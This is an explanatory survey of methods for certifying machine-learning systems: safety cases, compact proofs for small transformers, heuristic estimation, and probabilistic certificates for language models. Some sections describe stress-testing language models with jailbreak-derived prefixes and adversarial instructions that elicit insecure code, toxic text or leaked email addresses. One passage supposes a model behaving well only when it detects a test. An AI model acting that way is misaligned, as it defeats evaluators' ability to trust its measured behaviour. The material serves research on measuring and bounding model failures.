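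Exchangeability fails when conditions change, which is why success rates fell below the 90% target in the earlier test on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The system itself can also cause the change. A robot calibrated on pedestrians who ignore it may face different behaviour once people start stepping out of its way. Kwiatkowska describes a planner for a robot in a crowd that uses adaptive conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty in pedestrians' predicted paths. A separate safety check, called a shield, then blocks actions that are too risky. The system can be safe more often than its predictions are correct, since a pedestrian outside the predicted circle may still be far from the robot.

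### Failure rates in a safety case

Regulators and operators need to know about accidents as well as a network's errors. Dong and colleagues connect the two in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For the underwater vehicle, they first ask what could go wrong with each flow of data. For example, if the camera software misclassifies an object, the vehicle may plan a bad route and come too close to a pipeline. They then arrange such chains of events in a fault tree and use it to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of individual faults.

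A fault tree can reduce the reliability required of each component. Suppose an accident requires both the camera and the sonar to miss an obstacle, and each misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss an obstacle with probability $10^{-6}$. Testers could support each sensor's rate with about 3,000 failure-free trials, instead of the three million needed to test the pair together.

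But a second sensor helps less if both tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of obstacles in difficult scenes, which make up 1% of use, and none elsewhere. Each then misses one obstacle in 1,000 on average. If their misses are independent within difficult scenes, both miss the same obstacle with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$, a hundred times the $10^{-6}$ expected if their misses were independent across all use. The assessor therefore needs to test the two sensors together in difficult scenes.

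The argument also needs a target for the whole system. Dong and colleagues note that civil aviation based its targets on past accident rates that people considered acceptable. They suggest comparing the underwater vehicle with human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but there are few records of how often these people make mistakes.

Existing safety standards provide only part of the method for approving a learned component. Bensalem and colleagues explain that established standards, including DO-178C for aircraft software, concentrate on hazards caused by malfunctions. A neural network can cause an accident without malfunctioning, by giving a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input. ISO 21448 addresses such shortcomings, but Bensalem and colleagues found in 2023 that the guidance for learned components offered mostly general principles and left developers to choose concrete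 methods.

Even a complete reliability estimate for a classifier would leave gaps in the safety case. An object detector also has to locate each object, detect it in time and track it as it moves. Dong and colleagues develop a failure measure only for classification and leave the other three functions to future work.

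## Small transformers: proving average accuracy from an understood mechanism

Tests that find no failures support a statistical claim about average behaviour, but the tester may have been lucky with the sampled inputs. For a few artificial tasks, researchers can specify the input distribution exactly and try to prove a guarantee about typical behaviour without sampling error. The obvious proof runs the network on every possible input, but it quickly becomes far too long as the number of possible inputs grows.

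In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic interpretability to look for shorter proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what it computes. Someone who knows the computation may be able to show that it gives the right answer for a large group of inputs without running the network on each one.

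### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with its own random seed, to output the largest number in a sequence. In the main experiment, a sequence $t$ has $K = 4$ numbers between 0 and 63, and all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences are equally likely. For each network $F$, they wanted to prove the largest possible $b$ in

$$\Pr_{t}\big[\, F(t) = \max(t) \,\big] \ge b.$$

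Running a network on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across networks. For $K = 20$ there are about $10^{36}$ sequences, so this brute-force proof is infeasible.

These networks are far simpler than language models. Each has about 8,000 weights and a single attention head, which gives every number in the sequence a score $s$. Softmax turns these scores into weights $w_i$, and numbers with larger weights have more influence on the answer. Leaving out small terms that depend on position, the final score of an answer $c$ is

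$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, V(t_i, c) + D(t_K, c), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

Here $V(t, c)$ is what the head adds to the score of $c$ when all the weight is on the number $t$, and $D(t_K, c)$ is what the last number adds to that score without going through the head.

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely, and measurements on the others agreed with their findings. The attention score rises steadily with $t$, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, since for nearly every $t$, the largest entry $V(t, c)$ is the one with $c = t$, on average 21.7 above the others. The exceptions are numbers up to about 6, which matter only in the 0.01% of sequences with no larger number. The direct contribution is small, typically about 2.5.

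The sequence (40, 20, 20, 20) is easy because 40 gets almost all the weight, so its lead is close to 21.7. The sequence (40, 39, 39, 39) is hard because 40 gets only 53% of the weight and the three 39s share the rest. With average values, the head gives 40 a lead of $(0.534 - 0.466) \times 21.7 \approx 1.5$, which a direct contribution of 2.5 could overturn. A proof can use a rough limit on $D$ for the easy sequence but needs the actual values for the hard one.

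### Shortening the proof

Let $m$ be the largest number in a sequence. The network is right if $m$ scores higher than every wrong answer $c$. Multiplying its lead by the softmax denominator, which is positive, turns this condition into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(t_i)} \big[ V(t_i, m) - V(t_i, c) + D(t_K, m) - D(t_K, c) \big] > 0.$$

With $m$ and the last number fixed, each of the other numbers adds its own term to the sum, so the sum is lowest when all the other places hold whichever number has the lowest term. Checking (12, 50, 12, 20) and (33, 50, 33, 20) is therefore enough to cover (12, 50, 33, 20). A proof needs to examine only sequences with at most three different numbers, and there are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose those numbers, however long the sequence is. Gross and colleagues assume the worst possible order for the small position terms.

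The proof then counts the sequences that these checks cover and treats all others as errors. Consider the 7,651 sequences that end in 20 and have 50 as their largest number. If the checks involving 49 failed, the proof would count all 300 of these sequences that contain a 49 as errors, even if the network gets most of them right. Counting uncovered sequences as errors lowers the proved accuracy to an average of 95.3% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

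Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (64 here). They estimate that it takes $2^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), against $2^{47}$ for brute force. The brute-force figure is equivalent to 8 million operations per sequence, which seems too many for a network with 8,000 weights, so the real reduction is probably closer to a factor of tens of thousands than millions. On longer sequences, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for $K = 5$, 91.4% for $K = 10$ and 88.4% for $K = 20$, each in under two minutes.

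Going below cubic cost means never looping over three numbers at once. The proof must then bound parts of the calculation separately, for example by taking the worst value of $D$ over all last numbers. This loses information in the same way as interval bounds. Suppose $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is $-1$ or 1, and a proof needs the minimum of

$$10y + (-10y + z).$$

The true minimum is −1. Minimising the two parts separately gives $0 + (-11) = -11$, because their minima occur at different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues close much of this gap by moving the average over $z$ from one part to the other. The average of the second part is $-10y$, so moving it cancels the first part and leaves only $z$, whose minimum is −1. This works when one variable has a large effect and the other a small one, which they could tell from their understanding of the network.

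They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | FLOPs | Accuracy proved, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9 |
| Simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5 |
| Simplified attention scores, cruder error bound | $2^{22}$ | 28.4 |
| Simplified direct contribution | $2^{21}$ | 63.3 |
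| Simplified direct contribution, cruder error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003 |

The simplified versions keep only the strongest pattern in a table of numbers and bound the rest. They should save computation when the tables are large, but with 64 tokens they need as much computation as the plain sub-cubic proof and guarantee a lower accuracy. The last row amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. For comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

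For measuring accuracy alone, sampling works better than proof. If a network made 8 mistakes on 10,000 random sequences, a tester could claim more than 99.8% accuracy at 95% confidence, well above the cubic proof's 95.3%. Gross and colleagues regard the proofs partly as a measure of understanding. They counted the free numbers that someone would still have to look up after accepting a proof's account of the network. The count falls from about $2^{30}$ for brute force to $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof and $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic ones.

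### Modular addition and group operations

Finding a maximum is an unusually easy task to explain. Gross and colleagues planned to continue with modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, using one-layer transformers that also contain a layer of ReLUs. Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third. Another example is reordering five cards and then reordering them again.

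Group operations have already exposed a weakness of interpretability research. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, the opening example is a network trained on such a task, for which two teams had published explanations. Each seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations. (Jaburi also contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.)

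A proof could help settle such a dispute, because an explanation that misdescribes the network should lead to simplifications that lose accuracy. The results on finding the largest of four numbers partly support this. Sub-cubic proofs that replaced the attention scores with a single pattern tended to give higher accuracy bounds for networks in which that pattern dominated. In the clearest case, the degree of dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds between networks.

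But the table also shows that bounds for the same networks, with the same simplification of the attention scores, range from 28% to 68% depending only on how the proof handles the leftover error. A low bound may therefore result from bounding that error too loosely rather than from a wrong explanation.

### Compounding structureless errors

An explanation of a network covers its main pattern and leaves small remainders that look like noise. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify them as the main obstacle to extending their method. A proof has to put an upper bound on the combined effect of all the remainders. If nothing is known about how they combine, that bound has to allow for the worst case.

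Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 remainders, each equal to $+e$ or $-e$. If all of them have the same sign, the sum is $10{,}000e$, and a proof that knows only their sizes must allow for this. If the signs were independent coin flips, the standard deviation of the sum would be

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\; e = 100e,$$

and the chance of a sum beyond even $1{,}000e$ would be less than one in $10^{21}$. The proof has to allow for a coincidence that almost never happens, and so it gives a limit about 100 times the typical size.

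The gap widens when errors pass through several layers. A large matrix of random weights can leave the length of a typical input roughly unchanged while doubling the length of the worst-case input. After ten such layers, a typical error is still about its original size, but a bound that assumes the worst case at every layer has grown by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The steepness bounds that Leino and colleagues calculated for ordinary networks are very large for the same reason.

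Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product introduces a small error. Simplifying each matrix first and assuming the worst about how the errors combine gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would solve this, but the short proof was supposed to avoid that computation. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation that people could understand for why the errors don't accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates as a possible way forward.

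### The presumption of independence

The proposal for such estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that also funded the work of Gross and colleagues. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians. When they know the average values of two quantities but nothing about how the two are related, they provisionally assume

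$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if someone points out a correlation.

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs, or 5,239 below a million. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, while the effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and other odd primes lower that chance. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 1.32, to 6,917. Allowing for primes being more common among smaller numbers raises it to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

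Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, although this argument makes it seem almost certain. The same argument wrongly predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. One number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such arguments account for chance variation but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a correlation.

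They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ about it and returns a best guess,

$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n).$$

A program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, and one valid proof settles the matter. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments at all, and any later argument may change that number. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

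- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- For any proof that $X \ge 0$, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument makes no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
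- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six, and they could state the properties about irrelevant and unrelated things only informally. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products

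$$AB,\quad A(1-B),\quad (1-A)B,\quad (1-A)(1-B)$$

equals 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as ½, for a total of 2, although their sum is provably 1. Presuming independence gives ¼ for each and the correct total.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately do not require that every valid argument improve the estimate. Suppose a first estimate of 100 is correct only because two overlooked effects cancel, one adding 50 and the other subtracting 50. Someone who discovers only the effect that adds 50 will revise the correct estimate to 150.

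### Competing with sampling

For several years the Alignment Research Center had no agreed test of whether an estimator was good enough. *Competing with sampling*, a post about the centre's work in 2025, proposes testing whether the estimator predicts a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing time.

Sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs gives an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. Write $M_\theta(c, x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context, such as a question, and $x$ is the random input to average over. The centre conjectures that for every network there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights, with which an estimator $G$ achieves

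$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c, x)\big]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The contexts are there to prevent cheating. Without them, the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from trial runs. The centre does not define the term formally. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but 100 trial runs all return 1. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and still use an average of 0 for the rest, unless it had an explanation for why the output should be 1 elsewhere. The explanation may be as long and unreadable as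 the network, since only the estimator has to use it. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, started from a mechanism that people could understand.

The main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the basic layered networks described at the start. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running it.

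The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of each layer's distribution forward to the next layer. Cumulants of order one are the averages, and those of order two are the variances and covariances, as in

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \kappa[X, Y].$$

Setting the covariance $\kappa[X, Y]$ to zero gives the presumption of independence. Higher cumulants describe relations among three or more units and are all zero for a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to a chosen order and treats most of the higher ones as zero.

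A tiny network shows both the procedure and its error. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

with independent standard Gaussian inputs. Each inner ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, the outer ReLU would have a mean of $\sqrt{0.682/(2\pi)} \approx 0.329$. The true mean is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. In a wide random network each unit adds up hundreds of terms, which makes its distribution much closer to Gaussian.

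Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth, an improved version of the algorithm needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem applies to sufficiently wide networks with polynomial nonlinear functions and requires fairly high accuracy. They tested ReLU networks experimentally. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the algorithm began to perform worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants of order four. It did particularly well at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs.

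These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that in practice the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^k$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $k$ the highest order tracked, which would make deep, narrow networks the hardest. The Alignment Research Center made this problem a public contest with prizes. It allowed any method but said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. So far, though, the best methods on networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep have tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge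 is live*.

The leading samplers refine plain random sampling by choosing well-spaced inputs and skipping units that rarely become active, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's summary written with the help of a language model. One team cut its error by 17.6% by using an analytic estimate for the early layers to correct its samples. The same team's improved mechanistic estimator had less than a quarter of the error of the standard third-order algorithm, but about eight times that of the best-spaced samples. These figures come from contestants, and the organisers have not confirmed them.

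For the second phase, AIcrowd widened the networks to 1,024 units and cut the depth to 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. These changes lower $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, the ratio in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

Training creates a different difficulty because it can make particular high-order relations between units important, and the algorithm ignores most of these relations. The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. By the end of 2025, the center had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide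 to imitate a random one 16 units wide. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Estimates without an error bound

A user who needs a guarantee can object that a best guess with no limit on its error doesn't provide one. Christiano and colleagues concede much of this, saying that the estimates need not be calibrated and that, without a proof, a new consideration could completely change the answer. They think this is also why estimates are so much easier to obtain, since a proof has to rule out every possible correlation, while an estimate includes only those someone has noticed.

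The Alignment Research Center hopes to provide a guarantee about the estimator instead of about each network. It proposes to build the explanation alongside the network during training, and to prove that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. The theorem about random networks already has this form. If the mean squared error over random weights is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$. No such theorem exists yet for trained networks of practical interest. Even with one, a developer who deploys a single network could not tell whether it belonged to the 1%.

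The proposal also relies on the explanation being correct. Suppose a training procedure tries millions of random settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. A program that tracked the search can report that the weights are unusual, but the estimator has no quick way to check this and must rely on the report. The centre considers this acceptable because the program that writes the explanation is part of the method, and the accuracy theorem would cover both. It argues that requiring explanations the estimator can check would mean allowing extra time in proportion to the number of weights, or a billion times as long for a network with a billion weights.

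A mistaken explanation matters most for rare events. In the centre's illustration, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure makes them independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Suppose the explanation misses a situation that arises once in a billion inputs and triggers all three. Each condition is then only 0.1% more common than estimated, too small a difference for a few million samples to reveal, but a catastrophe is a billion times as likely as estimated.

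## Language models: certified probabilities and estimates of rare outputs

Researchers could specify the distribution of inputs exactly for the artificial tasks in the previous section, but not for a chatbot, which receives whatever people type. A chatbot also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce either a harmless or a harmful answer. Certificates for language models therefore concern probabilities over prompts, responses or both.

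### Small changes to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Balls around images were useful because near-copies of a picture have the same correct label. Near-copies of a prompt may need different answers, because adding, deleting or replacing even one token can reverse its meaning, as when someone deletes "not" from "do not send this file". Prompts that ask for nearly the same thing can also share few tokens, as "Could you put this into French?" and "Translate the text below into French" do, so a ball large enough to contain the paraphrases of a request would also contain a great many unrelated requests. A verifier can instead draw the ball around the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, but nearly all the points in such a ball correspond to no text that a user could type.

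A yes-or-no proof over a large set of prompts is also usually impossible, because the property is false somewhere in the set. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it futile to check that a model is fair on all inputs, because attacks can always find a few that produce unfair responses. It also rejects randomised smoothing, which would certify a smoothed model instead of the one people use, and the smoothed model needs orders of magnitude more computation to run. The remaining option is to certify how often the property holds.

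### Certificates from sampled prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start from a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as one sentence about a man's profession and the same sentence about a woman's. They put the same random prefix in front of each prompt, run the model, and let a detector $B$ compare the responses. The detector returns 0 if it finds no bias. With $L$ for the model and $\Delta$ for the distribution of prompt sets, the quantity to certify is

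$$\Pr_{(P_1,\dots,P_s) \sim \Delta}\big[\, B\big(L(P_1), \dots, L(P_s)\big) = 0 \,\big].$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, since there are about $10^{10{,}000}$ possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues draw 50 prefixes, count the biased results, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with at least 95% confidence. The method requires only the model's responses, so it also works for models whose weights are secret.

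The prefixes came from three distributions. Those from the first were random tokens. Those from the second mixed instructions from several known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), with a few tokens randomly replaced. Those from the third were made by adding noise to the model's internal representation of a jailbreak, which requires access to the model's weights. The table gives average results for 250 sentences about professions.

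| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak (%) | Certified range, random tokens (%) | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | 92–100 | 44–67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1 | 92–100 | 60–83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.9 | 92–100 | 80–96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 93–100 | 92–100 |

GPT-4 gave almost no biased responses with the original jailbreak, but noticeably more with variants of it. This result is the best argument for sampling prompts from a distribution instead of running a fixed test.

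The lower limit of 93% is the highest that any model could have reached, because 50 unbiased results out of 50 give a limit of $0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929$. Even that result is consistent with a failure rate of 7%. Certifying 99.9% would take about 3,700 results without a failure. The intervals also account only for sampling error. For these sentences, the detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, so the share of responses that people would call unbiased may lie outside the interval. Some models, including Claude, scored well partly because they refused to answer.

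Chaudhary and colleagues describe these specifications as local and average-case. Each certificate covers one set of prompts, which random prefixes vary in the way small pixel changes vary an image. The certified limit does not apply to an attacker who searches for the worst prefix.

### Questions with known answers

The same approach can certify that answers are correct if a program can generate questions together with their answers. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) does this with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. The program turns a random chain of links into a question. It then adds texts that contain the needed facts, along with distracting text about related things, and shuffles the texts. *Lumos* (2025) gives a simple example with a medical graph. The program picks a drug, a disease it treats and a disease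 for which it is contraindicated, then asks which drug fits both descriptions.

The graph supplies the right answer to every question, so the certificate covers correctness, unlike a certificate for an unlabelled photograph. Testers can also generate as many questions as their resources allow, and 1,000 questions give a 95% interval only about 6 percentage points wide. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh found that larger models did better at reading comprehension and that distracting or shuffled text consistently lowered performance. (In the work on bias, size made no consistent difference.) A later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), also varies the prompts with synonyms.

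Doctors do not phrase questions by walking through a graph, however, and a certificate for one distribution of prompts carries over to another only to a limited extent. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts in use, and suppose that no prompt is more than $r$ times as common under $D$ as under $\Delta$. Then

$$\Pr_{D}[\text{failure}] \;\le\; r \,\Pr_{\Delta}[\text{failure}].$$

With a certified failure rate of at most 7% and $r = 5$, the failure rate in use is at most 35%, but nobody knows $r$ for a public chatbot. If users write prompts that the certified distribution cannot produce, no finite $r$ exists for those prompts, and the certificate does not limit how often they fail.

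### Bounds on a single prompt's responses

A model's choice of words is random too, but for this part of the problem the distribution is known exactly. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability $\mu(s)$ of a whole response $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that a response obeys some rule is therefore

$$P = \sum_{s \text{ obeys the rule}} \mu(s).$$

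*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that bounds $P$ without sampling. The verifier grows a tree of partial responses. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved response, runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, and applies the rule to any response that is complete. The total probability of responses known to obey the rule is a lower bound on $P$, and one minus the total probability of known violations is an upper bound. Both bounds hold whenever the user stops the program.

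Suppose the rule forbids answering "Yes", and the model begins with "No" with probability 0.70, "Yes" with probability 0.25 and something else with probability 0.05. If it stops after "No" 90% of the time, the complete response "No" has probability 0.63. If it stops after "Yes" 80% of the time, the complete response "Yes", which violates the rule, has probability 0.20. After three runs of the model, $P$ must therefore lie between 0.63 and 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The gap of 0.17 is the total probability of the responses that the program has not followed to the end.

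A partial response is always at least as probable as any of its continuations. Wadhwa and colleagues use this to prove that no other search order resolves everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

They tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of failure: completing a line of code insecurely, producing toxic text, and revealing an email address from a leaked collection. For each kind, they combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions and drew 300 of the resulting prompts. A prompt is "risky" if the probability that a response breaks the rule is above 10%, and "safe" otherwise. The counts for two of the three kinds of failure follow.

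| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. For code, 46% of the prompts remained undecided.

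Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, with the highest ratio on the toxicity task. The ratio for code was 1.2, and for email addresses the two methods reached similar verdicts, though sampling took 13 times as many runs. The sampling method also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty, so it added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it drew. A tester who accepted 95% confidence could have settled many more prompts with the same samples. For example, the toxicity budget allowed 78 full-length responses, and if 47 of those were toxic, an ordinary confidence interval would put the rate far above 10%. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds are certain and do not change from run to run.

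BEAVER searches the most likely responses first and the tail of the distribution, where rare violations lie, last, although the paper presents it as a way to examine that tail. For code and toxicity, it stops at sequences with a probability of 0.001. A response of 32 tokens, the longest allowed in these tasks, has a probability of only $0.8^{32} \approx 0.0008$ if each token has probability 0.8, so fairly ordinary responses can fall below the cutoff. To save memory, the program also drops the least likely continuations at each step and counts them as unresolved. Dropping 1% of the probability at each of 32 steps would leave 28% unresolved. BEAVER can therefore show that a violation is common, but it is far from showing that one is rarer than one in a million.

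Longer responses are harder still, and many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such chains from two reasoning models and computed bounds only for the answer after each chain. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so a person who reviewed only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

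The bounds for single prompts can also be used to build a statistical certificate for a distribution of prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. *Lumos* describes a similar way to combine BEAVER's bounds with sampled prompts. Such a result depends on the chosen mixture of requests and adversarial instructions, and would change if users wrote different ones. BEAVER's bounds also hold only when the model samples tokens with exactly the probabilities it computes, but many services adjust those probabilities to favour likelier tokens. The method also needs the next-token probabilities, which developers can get for their own models but outsiders can get only for models with public weights.

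### One failure in a million

A threshold of 10% may suit insulting text, but some outputs would be unacceptable even once. Suppose a model produces such an output with probability one in a million per query, independently each time. The chances of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests and in ten million uses are

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01, \qquad 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

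The 10,000 tests would probably not find the output, but users would encounter it about ten times in ten million uses. By the $3/n$ rule, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. That rate would produce 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask how to estimate the probability of a rare output when sampling would take too much computation. Their second reason for wanting such estimates is that events too rare to appear in training can become common when the inputs change, especially if an attacker changes them. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in use at least a small probability, then checking that a catastrophic output is extremely improbable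 under it. By the inequality for $r$, if some prompts are a million times as common in use as in the wide distribution, keeping the failure rate in use below one in 1,000 requires a rate below $10^{-9}$ under the wide distribution.

### Searching for rare inputs and extrapolating from common ones

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers. Each input was a short sequence of independently drawn tokens, and the behaviour whose probability they estimated was the model giving one particular token, out of 48,262, the highest score as the next token. Eight input distributions imitated text such as Python code, English words and strings of hexadecimal digits. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimation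 methods could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few for the target to appear even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

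Suppose the model $M$ outputs $t$ exactly when two particular tokens appear in their places, each independently with probability 1/1,000. Ordinary sampling finds this once in a million inputs on average. If $q$ raises both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the samples succeed. Each success is weighted by $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the average is still one in a million.

The hard part is finding a good $q$. One method uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score, and makes helpful tokens more common at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

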